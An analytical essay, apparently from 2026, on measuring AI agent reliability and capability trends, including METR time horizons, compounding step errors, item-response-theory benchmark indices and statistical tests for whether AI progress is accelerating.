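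Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the general result that a logistic curve with β of 1 or less is compatible with constant risk within each task, and even with rising risk. Ord had mentioned in a 2025 footnote that mixing tasks of different difficulty might have this effect. Repeated runs can help separate differences between tasks from changes in risk within a task, because two attempts at the same task share its difficulty. If both attempts nearly always have the same outcome, differences between tasks explain much of the curve's gentle slope. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao finds no evidence that risk falls within a task, and some evidence that it rises for several leading models. These findings depend on the assumption that the first ten minutes of a long task are as hard as a ten-minute task, which Zhao's own experiments cast doubt on.

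### Why there is no measured 99% horizon

Researchers who want to leave an AI agent alone with important work care about success rates well above 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6 as first listed, the half-life model puts the 99% horizon at 0.0145 × 14.5 hours, or about 13 minutes. The logistic curve must pass through 80% at 1 h 03 min, so β is about 0.53 and the 99% horizon is about 9 seconds. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 90, and other reasonable treatments of the same model give different values. The last column of the table below comes from putting each pair of horizons into the formula for the curve.

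| How the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is drawn | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 13 min |
| Logistic, as first listed | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 03 min | 9 s |
| Weibull through the same two points | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 03 min | 3 s |
| Logistic, after METR's correction | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 19 s |
| Logistic, with one β for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 2 min |
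| Logistic, with every task under 15 min counted as a pass | 9 h | about 2 h | 4 min |

The last three rows draw on a March 2026 analysis by METR. The correction removed a penalty term that had made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. The bottom row tests how much odd failures on easy tasks matter. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so if a model passes only 90% of tasks where the curve predicts 99.9%, the fit flattens the entire curve. METR therefore refit the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. This change could only improve the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell by three hours while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

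METR also found that a single β for all models predicts results on unseen tasks better than a separate β for each. With a single β, the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is about 0.19 for every model. The fall from 0.25 to 0.07 in the first table may therefore be largely an artefact, so it is poor evidence that newer models are becoming less reliable relative to their 50% horizons. A ratio of 0.19 is still well below Ord's 0.32. Errors in the estimated task lengths also lower measured 80% horizons, though METR is very unsure by how much.

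None of the numbers in the last column is a measurement. Kwa estimates that fitting a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length, which is more than METR has in total. A model with 99% reliability would fail about three of the 300. Repeating the same few tasks hundreds of times would not help, because the failures that matter come from kinds of task missing from the suite. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect model would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR expects 99% horizons to follow a trend similar to the others. Ord calls them "deeply uncertain", because METR's data favour neither the Weibull nor the logistic curve, and the Weibull gives 99% horizons a twentieth as long as the logistic does.

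### How small errors compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, approach reliability from the single step. If each step succeeds with probability p, steps are independent and any mistake is fatal, an agent completes n steps with probability p^n. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. This is Ord's half-life counted in steps, and it explains why progress can look slow on one test and fast on another. A benchmark of single steps would show a rise from 99% to 99.5%, while the length of task the agent can complete half the time would double.

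Under the formula, a linear fall in the error rate makes task length grow faster than exponentially. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, task length doubles at regular intervals. But if the error rate starts at 1% and falls by a tenth of a percentage point a month, task length doubles in the first five months, doubles again in the next two and a half, and after nine months is ten times what it was. On a chart of horizons this would look like runaway growth, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. Kwa makes the related point that an AI able to do any task a person can would have an infinite horizon, so horizon growth must at some point become faster than exponential if such an AI ever arrives.

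Real models break the formula's assumptions, and Sinha and colleagues tested how. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by turn 15.

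Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but the models' accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models handled long histories better but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

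Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, no model tested could reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps at a required accuracy of 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps. However, the task is artificial, and the scoring gives no credit for correcting mistakes.

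Later work suggests that reasoning removes one cause of decline but not others. Zhao tested a reasoning version of a smaller Qwen3 model on chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The effect appeared in all four of Zhao's experiments, including one on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where the longer lists accounted for about half of it.

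Other researchers have found that models do worse on each of several unrelated problems when the problems are given together, and suspect that the models do less reasoning on each one. This does not easily explain Zhao's result, because the model wrote more text per step on the longer chains. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the rest as a new task, its error rate dropped back to the level of a short task. Whatever the cause, steps that a model can do in a short task become harder inside a long one, so an error rate measured on short tasks will underestimate the error rate on long ones.

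### Error rates and the automation of research

A research project takes many steps, such as forming a hypothesis, writing the code, running the experiment, noticing that a result looks wrong, and finding the bug. If a project took 1,000 steps and any mistake ruined it, an agent with a 1% error rate would finish about one attempt in 23,000. At 0.1% it would finish 37% of its attempts, and at 0.01% about 90%. So an agent could improve for years without completing a single project, then become dependable after two tenfold cuts in its error rate. Its error rate on shorter work would be falling the whole time, which makes that rate attractive as an early sign.

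Some research seems to need this kind of reliability. Kwa says that tasks where mistakes are costly and hard to spot may not be worth automating until the success rate passes 98%. A subtle bug in a three-month training run would be one such mistake. The amount of warning depends on the disputed tail of the curve. Under Ord's half-life, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. With the β first listed for Claude Opus 4.6, the lag is between twelve and thirteen doublings. At the pace of recent years, the first lag would last a couple of years and the second four or more.

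But most research mistakes don't ruin the whole project. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* argues that science and engineering are less like a chain than like building additions to a house, where one bad addition doesn't bring down the rest. Agents also recover from mistakes. In samples of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. The curve looks the same whether horizons grow because agents make fewer errors or because they repair more of them.

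People are not 99% reliable on METR's tasks either, and science still gets done because they check one another's work. They succeeded about half the time at 90-minute tasks, though they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a different horizon, the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than people, and finds that it grows much faster than METR's.

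Checking can also help agents a great deal, even if their error rate stays the same. Suppose an agent has the same 1,000 steps and 1% error rate, but a perfect test checks the work every 50 steps and sends the agent back to the last good point if something is wrong. Each block succeeds 61% of the time, so the agent needs about 33 block attempts to finish the project. Zhao's restart from step 24 suggests that the benefit could be larger, since shorter blocks may also lower the error rate.

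That calculation assumes that failures are random and that the test catches every faulty block. GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt, so retrying would raise its success rate there from about half to two thirds at most. Checking also means that the test, rather than the agent, has to be highly reliable. If the test catches only 90% of faulty blocks, the chance that the finished project is free of errors drops to 28%, and the test has to catch 99% to bring that chance back up to 88%.

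Some parts of AI research have good tests, such as whether a program runs faster or a model reaches the same score with less compute, but others do not. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with new tasks that included designing an evaluation METR's researchers would find useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Repeated attempts can help only if a person or model can recognise a good evaluation among the bad ones. Where a cheap and accurate test exists, a company can use more compute to increase reliability, and automation could arrive well before the 99% horizon reaches the length of a project.

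## Measured reliability on long tasks and its limits

The doubling time that METR reports for the 50% horizon has fallen from about seven months in March 2025 to about four in January 2026 and about 3.6 in November 2026. Part of that fall comes from new tasks and from fitting the trend to a later period, rather than from faster progress in AI. The measurements are also weakest for the newest horizons.

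### The record from 2019 to November 2026

In their original study, Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but that estimate was based on only six models (*METR Time Horizons*). By August 2025, the evidence for a speed-up looked stronger. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with a historical figure of 210 days.

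For Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and compared the doubling times with those from the original set:

| Models in the trend | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row barely changes because METR kept the original estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the models were mostly the same, but the trend steepened because the new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The drop in doubling time from 165 days to 131 makes progress look a quarter faster, mostly because the test changed.

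The choice of period matters even more. With the same tasks and method, the doubling time is 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, with tasks that should take people far longer than any in the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between January's figures of 131 and 89 days. The update is therefore good evidence that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 continued through 2026, but not that growth sped up again, as it would in an intelligence explosion. The slowdown forecast in *METR Time Horizons* for 2026 or 2027 hasn't appeared yet.

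### Whether the 80% horizon is keeping pace

Over three years, the 80% horizon has grown almost as fast as the 50% horizon. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 37 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every 4.6 months and the 80% horizon about every 5.1 months.

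The last of those years looks worse for reliability. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, but the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. The gap between the two horizons opened late and unevenly. GPT-5 raised both records by about a quarter in August 2025, according to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Claude Opus 4.5 then had twice GPT-5's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. Opus 4.6 more than doubled the 80% horizon a few months later.

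METR considers the two trends very similar, and the lag in 2025 may be largely due to how the curves are fitted. Companies' records of their own research are more worrying on this point.

### What happens near the top of the scale

METR's suite began to run out of hard tasks in early 2026. The fit places a model's 50% horizon at the task length where the model goes from mostly passing to mostly failing. If the model passes nearly everything, there are few failures to locate that point, so the estimate depends on a small number of very long tasks.

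*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the November pace. On this evidence alone, the model could have been four months behind its central estimate or nine months ahead of it. The top of the range is also more than twice as long as any task in METR's suite, which had none over 30 hours.

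Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty in time-horizon estimates. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But tasks of the same length differ in subject and messiness, and with so few long ones, the estimate depends heavily on which are included. METR regards this as a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis. *How to game the METR plot* similarly argues that a model can get a much longer measured horizon by solving a few of the longest tasks through luck or overfitting.

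By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its chart ended that month with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and the replacement chart came more than six months later. At the November growth rate, time horizons would have more than tripled during that gap. This is a serious fault in a warning system, because the best models become unmeasurable, and this happens sooner if progress speeds up.

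Another weak point is that METR estimated most of the human times for the long tasks. ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in these times matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimated, all the horizons double, so the slope stays the same.

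An error that grows or shrinks with task length would distort the trend, though. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Their quick times would make hard tasks look shorter than they are, so the newest models' abilities would be underestimated and growth would look slower than it was. If estimates of how long people take become too high as tasks get longer, growth would look faster than it was. The November suite includes tasks of the lengths at which timing people is most expensive, so this kind of error matters more than it used to.

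### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI comes from an October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, done with Drew Nguyen. They fitted a single difficulty curve to all the models at once, allowing it to rise at different rates as tasks got longer but never fall. To test it, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. The curve scored better than the straight line in METR's formula on all 12 of their measures, although the advantage for most individual models was too small to be certain.

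The new method changes the results most for models with horizons in or near the range where the curve is flat, and it moves some of those results outside METR's original 95% intervals. It makes almost no difference for the strongest models.

The speed-up can't be dismissed as a product of the flat stretch, where a large multiple takes little improvement, even though nearly half of the doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 fall within it. METR's horizon rose from under 4 minutes to 320 between those two models. Fithian and Nguyen also estimated each model's general ability from its results on every task, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Because METR's formula draws a straight line through the flat stretch, its horizons never made the jump that a correct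 conversion into minutes would have shown. The published trend is therefore a good record of growing ability, but its values are misleading when read as hours of human work.

That distinction will matter more as tasks get longer. Nobody knows whether the curve stays straight beyond 30 hours. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than day-long ones, a modest improvement could raise horizons measured in human time from a day to a week. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons could stall even while models keep improving at the same rate. Fithian and Nguyen recommend publishing the difficulty curve alongside the horizons so readers can see which is happening.

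The time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to whether a model can do it. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage only about two minutes of physical coffee-making. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's chance of doing it, although price should roughly follow hours of work. Even in mathematics, where METR's horizons resemble those for software, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) concludes that a horizon depends on the people chosen for comparison, the kind of problem and the mix of attempts. A "one-week horizon" therefore describes a model's results on one collection of tasks and doesn't show that the model can do a week of someone's job.

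### Comparing models with people

A fixed 50% threshold is also odd because people don't meet it on long tasks either. The curve fitted to METR's human testers puts their success rate at only 22% on 16-hour tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore uses the task length at which the model's curve crosses the human one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. Horizons based on this crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

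The difference is startling, but much of it follows from the geometry of two falling curves. With the logistic formula, the crossing point t* is:

ln t* = (β_m × ln h_m − β_p × ln h_p) ÷ (β_m − β_p)

Here h_m and h_p are the 50% horizons of the model and of people, and β_m and β_p measure how steeply their curves fall. The testers' curve passes through 50% at about 90 minutes and 22% at 16 hours, which makes β_p about 0.54. If every model has a β_m of 0.84, roughly what METR finds when it fits a single steepness, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon multiplies the crossing point by about seven. If the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months, the human-relative horizon would then double every 2.4 months, with no change in the pace of AI progress.

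Flatter model curves account for most of the remaining difference, but a flatter curve can raise the crossing point while making a model less reliable on shorter tasks. GPT-5's crossing point implies a β_m of about 0.87. Lowering that to 0.65 while keeping its 50% horizon the same would raise the crossing point from 4.5 hours to about 18. This hypothetical model would be worse than GPT-5 at every task shorter than 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon would fall from 28 minutes to 16. When the two curves become equally steep, the crossing point goes to infinity. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached equal steepness, but METR's later work suggests that much of the apparent flattening came from the fitting method.

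The post also compares a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, with an exponential. The hyperbola is strongly preferable for the human-relative horizon, but the two curves fit the ordinary 50% horizon about equally well. On the hyperbola, AI would become more reliable than METR's testers at every task length in September 2026, or in April 2027 if people could really complete 80% of the 16-hour tasks. According to the post, these comparisons are sensitive to which models are included, and it leaves out the oldest ones as unsuitable.

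METR itself puts little weight on the human success rates because its testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. A tester who gives up on a 16-hour task that pays a modest fee is a poor stand-in for an engineer whose project depends on it. Comparing AI with human success rates still makes sense, since a company deciding whether to hand work to AI will compare it with its staff rather than with a fixed percentage. But a proper comparison would require success rates for motivated professionals on long tasks, which are even more expensive to collect than completion times.

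### Consistency and paid work

On METR's tasks, a model that fails a task once usually fails it again. Fithian and Nguyen found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the attempts either all passed or all failed. If each run were an independent draw from the fitted success rate, the share would be about 60%.

Random slips are easier to see on questions that models can nearly always answer. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google assembled 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% correctly on one try. The average fell to 86% when models had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the question. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get five in a row right about 86% of the time, so occasional mistakes are enough to explain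 the result. Most of the errors were in visual perception, which matters less for AI research than for many other jobs.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a single average success rate hides too much. They also measure how consistently an agent behaves across repeated runs, how well it copes with small changes to a task, how predictable its failures are, and how much damage they do. Across 14 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Those models are older than the best ones of November 2026, but the distinction between capability and reliability still holds, and a manager can't tell from a rising 50% horizon alone which jobs will go wrong.

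The trend looks more favourable on paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The projects have clients and awkward files, and people compare the results rather than an automatic scorer. Such a rise in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI has improved only on tidy benchmarks.

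Still, 41.3% means most of the projects fall short. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were at the top of Epoch's own capability index at the time.

### Reliability inside AI companies

The tasks most relevant to an intelligence explosion are those that AI researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform on the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

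A 50% horizon of two to four hours is far shorter than the work week that METR's newer tasks suggest. The difference is larger at 80% reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons and compares them with company data. For matching models, the converted 80% horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's estimate. That implies an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

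Several things weaken this comparison. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, well above the 16 hours at which METR's old suite became unreliable. METR also bases its task lengths on how long people new to the task take. If OpenAI uses the time its own staff would need, a gap like the 5- to 18-fold one between METR's contractors and its maintainers would account for much of the factor of 33. Naam also responds to critics who suspect that some of the internal tasks were impossible. This objection is strongest for the 80% horizon, because if a fifth of the tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

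Agents do some kinds of work better than others, which probably lowers the 80% horizon too. An agent that is good at monitoring training runs and bad at inference code has a low 80% horizon on the two combined, but a company can give agents the monitoring and leave the inference code to engineers. Averages over all research tasks therefore understate how much work a company can already hand over, though they do show why it can't hand over everything.

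Naam's argument about growth is harder to answer. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. Differences in how the two sides count human hours can't explain this, because multiplying every horizon by a constant doesn't change the growth rate. Perhaps researchers gave the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would keep the success rate down. Four months is also a short period for such a noisy quantity. But if the internal figure keeps growing slowly through 2027 while METR's horizons grow tenfold a year, METR's horizons will be a poor guide to how well agents perform on research work.

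### Tasks that need judgment

A program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks and most of the tasks on which companies train models by trial and error. This training method is harder to use when success has no clear definition or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up it found in capability trends is concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check. METR has direct evidence of a similar gap, since agents do substantially worse when its staff judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

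The November update therefore added tasks that depend on judgment. On the evaluation-design task, models produced nothing that METR's researchers found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the agent-reliability study, welcomed the new tasks and said the result didn't surprise him, but he said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

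These results make it unlikely that the models available in November could run a research programme alone. They are weaker evidence about whether AI is speeding up research. Agents that reliably do the checkable parts of research can speed up the work while people choose the projects. In that case, a long time horizon on checkable tasks would overstate the speedup.

A score of zero is also limited as an early sign because, like a saturated benchmark, it stays the same while models improve. It can't show whether they are one generation away from a useful evaluation or five. The philosophy task is better in this respect because models can approach human performance gradually. For the design task, METR would need to grade how far each proposal falls short, not only whether a researcher would use it. Until it does, the first warning from that task will be an evaluation good enough to use, and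 by then AI will already be doing some of the work that people now expect to slow AI progress.

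## Statistical tests for a speed-up in capability trends

A benchmark can't separate models whose scores are all stuck at zero or near 100%. Merging many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale avoids this problem, because some of them will still separate the models. Analysts can then test whether progress on the scale has sped up. Most of the evidence comes from the ECI and the AECI, Anthropic's internal version, which adds private benchmarks and unreleased models.

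### Merging benchmarks into one scale

The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Its central formula gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

probability of success = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model succeeds 88% of the time when its ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% of the time when it is two units below.

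This lets us compare models that never took the same test. Suppose a is 1 throughout, and model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark while model B scores 88%. B is then two units above A. If B scores 12% on a much harder benchmark and C scores 50%, C is two units above B and four above A. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, and the ECI uses the same approach. They applied the formula to whole benchmarks because many developers publish only an average score.

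Scores near 0% or 100% on a benchmark give poor estimates of ability. A rise from 50% to 51% implies a gain of 0.04 units of ability, but a rise from 98% to 99% implies a gain of 0.7. The best models score near 100% on most benchmarks, so estimates of their ability depend on the few hard benchmarks where they still score well below that.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves θ − b, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving every a also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. As a rough guide, the relation that Ho and colleagues found between their ability estimates and METR's time horizons implies that one ECI point corresponds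 to a time horizon about 17% longer.

A speed-up is a ratio of two slopes, so it doesn't depend on the index's arbitrary unit, but it does depend on the choice of benchmarks. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index. The mix of benchmarks also affects comparisons between companies. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the OpenAI model a score of 166 overall, 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software alone. The six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress at the recent pace.

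### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which tested four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which tests machine-learning programming. For each metric, the researchers compared eight curves. In the formulas below, y is the capability score, t is time, and the other letters are fitted constants.

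| Curve | Formula | What it means for the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and change when reasoning models arrive |
| Line with an optional bend | One segment, or two that meet | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
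| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, because a flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line. It fitted each curve to the early data, which for the ECI meant models up to June 2024, and measured its prediction error over the next six months. It then added the next data point, refitted the curve and predicted again, repeating this through the data. Under this method, called expanding-window cross-validation, a curve that bends only to fit noise should forecast poorly.

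The ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across the three. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The result held when Epoch AI changed which models it included, for example by using only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

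Several of the upward-bending curves forecast almost as well, though. The study therefore shows that the pace rose, but not whether it then settled at a new constant level or kept rising, as it would in a runaway.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best. The benchmark allows a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up.

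In an update using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the ECI records since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the line fitted to non-reasoning models. It also starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

This break is the best-documented acceleration in recent AI, but AI help with research is a poor explanation for it. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five months after the break, had a 50% time horizon of only about an hour. Changes in method explain the break better, because the switch to reasoning models came within a few months of heavier reinforcement learning and more compute spent on running the models. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes, but people devised all of them. A real doubling of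 the pace can therefore last for years without AI speeding up AI research. This break is also the only clear doubling in the ECI's record up to September 2026, so an observer who sees another should treat a new training method as a serious candidate for the cause from the start.

*METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years at this faster pace would make models' time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, even if growth then returned to its old rate.

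### Anthropic's slope ratio and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic uses a simpler test on the AECI. It chooses one model as the breakpoint, fits a straight line to its record-setting models on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means that the pace hasn't changed. In April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public, and the ratio jumped:

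| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The two ratios differ so much because a late breakpoint leaves very few models after it. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. Over that span, an error of 2.5 points in a single score shifts the slope by 15 points a year, about as much as the entire earlier slope. The estimated speed-up also depends on the dates used. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts the jump as six months of progress in two months, a threefold speed-up, or in three months, a twofold speed-up, if Mythos Preview needed another month before a full release.

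The distance above the old trend is a steadier measure than the slope ratio. When Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, the slope was 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the usual scatter. Opus 4.7 didn't lower the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the ratio counts only record-setting models.

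Of several explanations, Todd finds two most plausible: a fluke or some catching up by Anthropic, and an unusually large training run. The case for catching up is strong. Converting the AECI scores to Epoch AI's scale puts Mythos Preview at about 161, when Epoch's trend line for the whole industry was at 159.5. Opus 4.6 had been 2.2 points below that line two months earlier. So more than half of Anthropic's unusual gain only brought it level with the industry's trend, and a company can catch up by adopting methods its competitors already use. However, the conversion is not an independent measurement, because it uses the same AECI scores. Todd had also heard that 161 was slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

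The evidence for a larger training run is indirect. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. If AECI points are about the same size as ECI points, Cunningham and colleagues' relation between training compute and ECI scores implies that a training run 2.4 times above trend would account for all 5.8 points. Using Meta's LLaMA models, Ho and colleagues estimated a weaker effect of compute, which would require a run a little over four times above trend. Either way, a fivefold increase would be enough, but Anthropic couldn't repeat it every two months. Opus 4.7, a smaller model finished at about the same time, also fits this explanation. If Anthropic's researchers had tripled their pace, Opus 4.7 should have gained too, unless they saved their best methods for the larger model.

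Benchmark selection may have exaggerated the jump. Todd guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while mathematics counts for more at the top of the ECI. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's models are relatively better at coding than at math. But a constant advantage in coding would raise every Claude model's score without changing the slope of the trend, so selection can explain the jump only if Mythos Preview improved unusually fast on the tasks that dominate the AECI. Todd would still watch the AECI more closely, since agentic coding matters more for starting a feedback loop.

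Models may also be learning general planning and error-correction skills, in which case progress on agentic tasks should keep speeding up. A commenter on Todd's post replied that junior programmers who do well on tasks lasting several weeks are not automatically good at planning a project that lasts years.

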